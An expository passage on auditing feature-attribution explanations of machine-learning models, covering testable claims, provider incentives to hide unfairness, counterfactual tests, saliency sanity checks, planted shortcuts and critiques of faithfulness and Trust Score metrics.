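1. State the claim as a prediction about the model's behaviour, so that a test can prove it wrong.
2. List everyone who could have altered the input, the model, the explainer or the score, because this affects how much a map is worth as evidence.
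3. Test the prediction on the model directly. If the result settles the matter, the evaluator doesn't need the map.
4. If the map still matters, test the explainer and the score on cases with known answers.
5. Fix the settings before looking at any results, and report the whole feasible set, so that nobody can pick the most welcome result.
6. Limit the conclusion to what the tests covered.

### Stating the claim and listing who could interfere

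"Gender has 0.06% of the weight" correctly describes the map for the bank that hid its reliance on gender, but it doesn't predict what will happen to any applicant. A better claim is "If we change the gender on an application, and anything that has to change with it, fewer than 1% of decisions will change". To make this claim, the evaluator has to decide which applicants to test, what to change and how large an effect would matter.

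For the second step, the evaluator notes who collected the test inputs, who trained the model and could have replaced it since, who chose the explainer and its settings, and who computed the score. The evaluator can take over each of these jobs, as far as their access to the model allows, or record that the result depends on the honesty of whoever did it. A certified map covers only part of the entry on test inputs, because it guards only against very small changes to them.

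### What a clean map is worth

The provider's motive matters most when a map looks reassuring. In an invented example, suppose a fair model gives a clean map, with almost nothing on gender, 95% of the time. An unfair model does so 20% of the time if its provider is neutral, and 90% if its provider wants to hide the unfairness and knows how.

If an evaluator sees 100 fair models and 100 unfair ones, each model has a 50% chance of being fair before the evaluator looks at its map. With neutral providers, 95 fair models and 20 unfair ones have clean maps, so a model with a clean map has an 83% chance of being fair (95/115). With motivated providers, 95 fair models and 90 unfair ones have clean maps, so the chance is 51% (95/185) and the evaluator learns almost nothing from a clean map.

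By contrast, five fair models have a damning map, meaning one that puts a lot of weight on gender. So do 80 unfair models if their providers are neutral, or 10 if their providers are motivated.

| | Neutral provider | Motivated provider |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model is fair after a clean map | 83% | 51% |
| Probability that the model is unfair after a damning map | 94% | 67% |

An explanation map that makes a model look unfair is still some evidence of unfairness when it comes from the model's provider, because a provider who wants to look fair has no reason to produce one. A competitor, or anyone else who wants the model to look bad, does have a reason to produce such a map, so a favorable map is more credible from them than an unfavorable one.

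An evaluator who is unsure about the provider's motive can weight the two cases by how likely each is. If a quarter of the providers of unfair models would hide the problem, 37.5% of unfair models have clean maps, and a clean map raises the probability that a model is fair to 72%.

A second clean map from another explainer would raise the probability from 83% to 96%, but only if the two explainers' mistakes were independent. For the bank with the flat tax, the mistakes aren't independent, because the same redundant column distorts all the maps.

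### Testing the prediction directly

The simplest direct test uses paired inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. The bank's model is a logistic regression, so its score is the log-odds of approval (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of approval to the probability of refusal). For an applicant with an income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in tax, changing the recorded gender from man to woman lowers the log-odds by 1.8 and the probability of approval from 72% to 30% in both versions of the model. Income and tax do not change, so they remain consistent with each other. Two queries are therefore enough to show that the altered model uses gender, even though its map hides this.

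A feature with many possible values needs more queries, because the model might respond to some values and not others. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many would be enough. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by ε, and knows that the output never changes by more than L per unit. The evaluator tries n random values in the range and reports a dependence if the output ever changes. If the model ignores the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the model does respond, the test detects it with a probability of

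1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The formula works because an output that changes at a rate of at most L needs a width of at least 2ε/L to rise by ε and fall back. Each value drawn at random from a range of width δ therefore has at least a 2ε/(Lδ) chance of falling within that width. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that chance is at least 40%, and five queries detect the effect at least 92% of the time.

The number of queries needed rises very quickly when several features can vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give a detection rate above 90%. For 20 features, they calculate that it takes about 200 million. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case. An evaluator can often avoid needing so many queries by asking a coarser question. Removing the whole source tag, for example, took only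 two queries per horse picture.

The evaluator can also retrain the model without the feature and compare the decisions. Retraining alone changes some decisions, so this test needs a control in which the model is retrained with the feature included. If 2% of decisions change between ordinary training runs and 30% change without the gender column, the column clearly matters to the training procedure. But this doesn't show how the deployed model works. Retraining is most useful to a developer who is deciding whether to drop a feature, or to an auditor who has the training data.

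### When direct tests fail

A direct test can miss a model's dependence on a feature when other features are correlated with it. Suppose the bank's model uses the applicant's title, Mr or Ms, instead of the gender column. Changing the recorded gender now has no effect, though the model still refuses every woman. Retraining without the gender column would miss the problem too. The evaluator has to change gender and title together, but it is much less clear whether to change the applicant's first name, occupation or history of part-time work as well. Comparing approval rates for men and women avoids this decision, but it can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of a real difference in income.

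Unrealistic pairs can show a dependence that will never affect an applicant. If an evaluator raises income from 0.5 to 0.6 but leaves tax unchanged, the altered model's score rises by 40.01. If the evaluator also raises tax to 0.24, as the higher income requires, the score rises by 0.01, exactly as in the original model. Leaving tax unchanged therefore wrongly suggests, as the map did, that the model depends mostly on money.

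The hardest problem is deciding what to test. Twenty features have 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, and a photograph has no fixed list of features. According to *Salient ImageNet* (2021), most earlier methods for finding spurious features, meaning those not essential to the true label, needed people to list the candidates first. Its own method takes the candidates from the internal features of an image classifier. For each of 232 classes, the researchers chose five of these features and showed online workers the pictures that activated each one most strongly. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one.

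Attribution maps can also suggest candidates, but an evaluator who tests many suspicions on samples of people should expect some false alarms, about five in every hundred tests at the usual 5% threshold. It helps to rerun any positive test on new applicants.

### Does the map depend on the model?

If the map still matters after the direct tests, the evaluator needs to know whether the explainer works. At a minimum, its maps should depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images.

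Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the first test, even when every layer was randomized. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the team compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and ranking pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring sign, gave an order similar to the trained network's. When the ranking took sign into account, its correlation with the trained network's ranking fell to zero almost at once. Someone who looked only at the heatmaps could have mistaken a partly random network for a trained one.

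Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noise scores extremely well on these tests. A program that ignores the model and prints new random numbers every time would get nearly the best possible score, because its maps never resemble one another. The tests therefore favour noisy explainers, so a better score doesn't mean a better explainer.

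They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when layers are randomized. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, whether they are trained or random, so an accurate map would leave the lake blank in both cases. This is a good argument when only the upper layers are random, but it doesn't explain why a map would stay the same after every layer has been randomized.

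*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers an explanation for that case too. When a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to its edges. The researchers therefore built pictures with two objects and trained one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. On these pictures, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. An evaluator should run the randomisation test on the task in question rather than rely on a published list of explainers that passed.

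If an explainer fails the test, the evaluator has good reason to look for another, but passing shows only that its map depends on the model in some way. The gradient map of the flat-tax bank, for example, passes easily because it is a list of the model's weights.

### Planting a shortcut

A stricter test uses a model that is known to rely on a particular feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of pre-pubertal children and trained networks to estimate bone age. They first checked whether a network relied on the tag by adding it to untagged X-rays that the network had put in another age group. They counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of those predictions changed to "pre-puberty". For the comparison network, the figure had to be below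 10%. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

The table gives the similarity between each explainer's map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. All the pictures contained the tag.

| Explainer | Hands, network relies on the tag | Hands, network ignores the tag | Dogs, network relies on the tag | Dogs, network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
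| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four explainers highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it to a large extent when the network didn't. With dogs, the gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely for the network that ignored the tag. An evaluator who planted a shortcut but skipped the comparison network would have thought the explainers worked well.

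The tag is also an easy case because people can see it. All the explainers had trouble revealing the shortcut when it was a blurred background. A map can also miss an obvious shortcut if the picture doesn't contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training images. The network misclassified a test picture that had no patch, so Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the shortcut there. The researchers found it by identifying the training images that most influenced the prediction, which showed sheep with the patch.

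People may not change their decisions even when an explainer reveals a shortcut, as *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) warned after a user study. In the 2022 experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The maps made people less sure about the classifier but didn't lead them to reject it. Only people who had been warned and used a method called TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, so using it is much like testing a specific suspicion directly.

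### Testing the score

An evaluator who compares explainers with a faithfulness score should test the score too. If an explainer scores barely better than a random ordering with similar clumps, either the explainer or the score is uninformative.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more thorough test, MetaQuantus, which adds noise to the images or the weights and recomputes the score. The score should barely change if the noise is too small to change the prediction, and should change a lot if the noise is large enough to do so. MetaQuantus averages four measures of this into a number from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, which resembles the deletion score, got 0.698, and faithfulness correlation got 0.480.

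No score reached 1, but this is less serious than it sounds because one of the four measures is an average p-value, which would be about 0.5 for a score that small noise shifts only at random. The measure of ranking is more informative. Hedström and colleagues compared three explainers on ImageNet, so a random ranking would put each explainer in its original place a third of the time. After small noise, pixel-flipping kept explainers in their original places 71% of the time, and faithfulness correlation 34%. For a single photograph, the ranking by faithfulness correlation was therefore barely better than random, although an average over many photographs could still be stable.

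Hedström and colleagues say that such tests can show that a score is reliable but not that it is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. For example, an evaluator could define a "faithfulness score" as the model's confidence and break ties between explainers alphabetically. Small noise would barely change the score, large noise would usually lower it, and the ranking of explainers would never change, but the score wouldn't measure anything about the explanations.

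### Fixing the settings and reporting the result

Tests on known cases also let the evaluator choose settings before seeing any results for the model under evaluation. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on this choice when explaining classifiers that detect network attacks. Standard LIME creates variants that break basic rules of network traffic, such as a record whose average packet size exceeds its maximum. The team changed the sampling so that every variant obeyed the rules.

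With this change, the correlation that measured LIME's faithfulness changed sign in 5 of 12 cases. In six cases where standard LIME had named the same top features on every run, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575 with rule-abiding variants. Integrated Gradients fell from second to third among the four explainers of the neural network. The team changed the sampling and the repair of invalid records together, so the results don't show which mattered more. A record can also obey all the rules and still be unlike any real traffic.

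An evaluator could defend the rule-abiding settings as more realistic and the standard ones as more widely used, so both belong in the feasible set. The evaluator should report the result for each. A summary such as the mean resilience rank can accompany the separate results but shouldn't replace them. If the verdict changes between defensible settings, the evaluator should call the evaluation inconclusive.

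The evaluator should also conclude no more than the test supports. Suppose the evaluator changes the gender on 300 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that changing the gender would alter fewer than 1% of decisions for similar applicants. This doesn't show that the model is fair, because the evaluator tested only recorded gender, not job titles, and only on this version of the model and this group of applicants.

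### A checklist and a Trust Score

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to make this kind of evaluation routine. In July, Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. The first items define the question, for instance which output the map explains and what counts as a feature. Others cover the baseline, sampling and random seeds. The last three are a randomisation test, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that might apply.

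The checklist would prevent many misunderstandings. Much of the disagreement in the loan example disappears once a report states the comparison group. But the bank with the flat tax could fill in every item truthfully, and its gradient map would do well on the randomisation, faithfulness and stability tests. Readers would be warned only if the bank mentioned, under the last item, that income and tax move together. The checklist doesn't cover who controlled the model, how many settings the analyst tried or whether anyone tested the model's behaviour directly. Sarpong and Commey designed it for reporting, not auditing, and an auditor would need to add those three items.

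In August, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, proposed a single Trust Score. It is the average of robustness, meaning how little the map changes under noise, and fidelity, which they define as

1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|

Ralinirina and colleagues say that a fidelity near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably changes the prediction, but under their formula it means the prediction barely changes. For example, fidelity is 0.25 if the output falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and 1 if it stays at 0.8. Their published results follow the formula. For LIME on a neural network that predicts malnutrition in Madagascar, fidelity was 0.984 with the top three features removed. They conclude that these features are important, but removing them changed the prediction by only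 1.6% on average.

The error affects the ranking. The last column of the table uses the published figures but replaces fidelity with 1 minus fidelity.

| Model and explainer | Published Trust Score | With fidelity reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.850 | 0.55 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.812 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), SHAP | 0.799 | 0.68 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.756 | 0.44 |
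| Neural network, SHAP | 0.729 | 0.47 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.640 | 0.52 |

LIME on the neural network falls from second place to last.

Correcting the formula would not stop people from gaming the score. An explainer that gives every input the same map, marking only features the model ignores as important, has perfect robustness. Even with zero fidelity, it would get 0.5 on the corrected score, which is higher than three of the six real combinations got. It would get an even higher published score, because removing ignored features doesn't change the model's output. A provider could also game the score by putting more weight on robustness, since Ralinirina and colleagues leave the weights to the user's judgement. They acknowledge that a single number loses nuance and that their data set, with 253 records, is small.

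Averaging several measures encourages gaming because a high score on an easy measure can make up for a low score on a hard one. El-Mahmoud and colleagues instead report six measures separately, including faithfulness, stability and cost. An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no answer could set a minimum for each measure. People could still try to game each one, but a high stability score couldn't make up for a useless explanation.

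### Models simple enough to read

An evaluator could avoid most of these steps if the model were simple enough to understand without an explainer. With the lender's weighted sum, for example, anyone can see that each missed payment subtracts 0.5 points for every applicant. An auditor can also check the lender's honesty with only a few queries. If the auditor knows that the model is a weighted sum of three features, they can work out the constant and all three weights from four well-chosen queries, and a few more would probably expose a lender that had lied about the type of model.

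People can misinterpret a model even when they can read it. The altered bank model is also a weighted sum, but a reader who compares its weights will conclude that gender hardly matters. The reader should instead compare how much the score can change across real applicants. Gender moves the score by 1.8, while income and tax, which always move together, can move it by at most 0.1. A regulator could make this mistake less likely by requiring lenders to remove redundant columns.

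Correlated columns make a model's weights harder to interpret, even when nobody is hiding anything. Bensmail's cancer classifiers were also weighted sums, and which genes ranked highest depended on the training penalty. A readable model can also discriminate through a proxy for gender, and its weights don't show which columns are proxies.

A readable model also has to be small. A person can check three weights, but probably not 83, and a weighted sum of 150,000 pixels is no easier to understand than a heatmap. For photographs and text, there may be no readable model that works well enough. For a loan decision based on a dozen columns, a lender can train both a readable model and one that needs an explainer, then compare their errors on new applicants. If the readable model is about as accurate, the lender has little reason to use the other.
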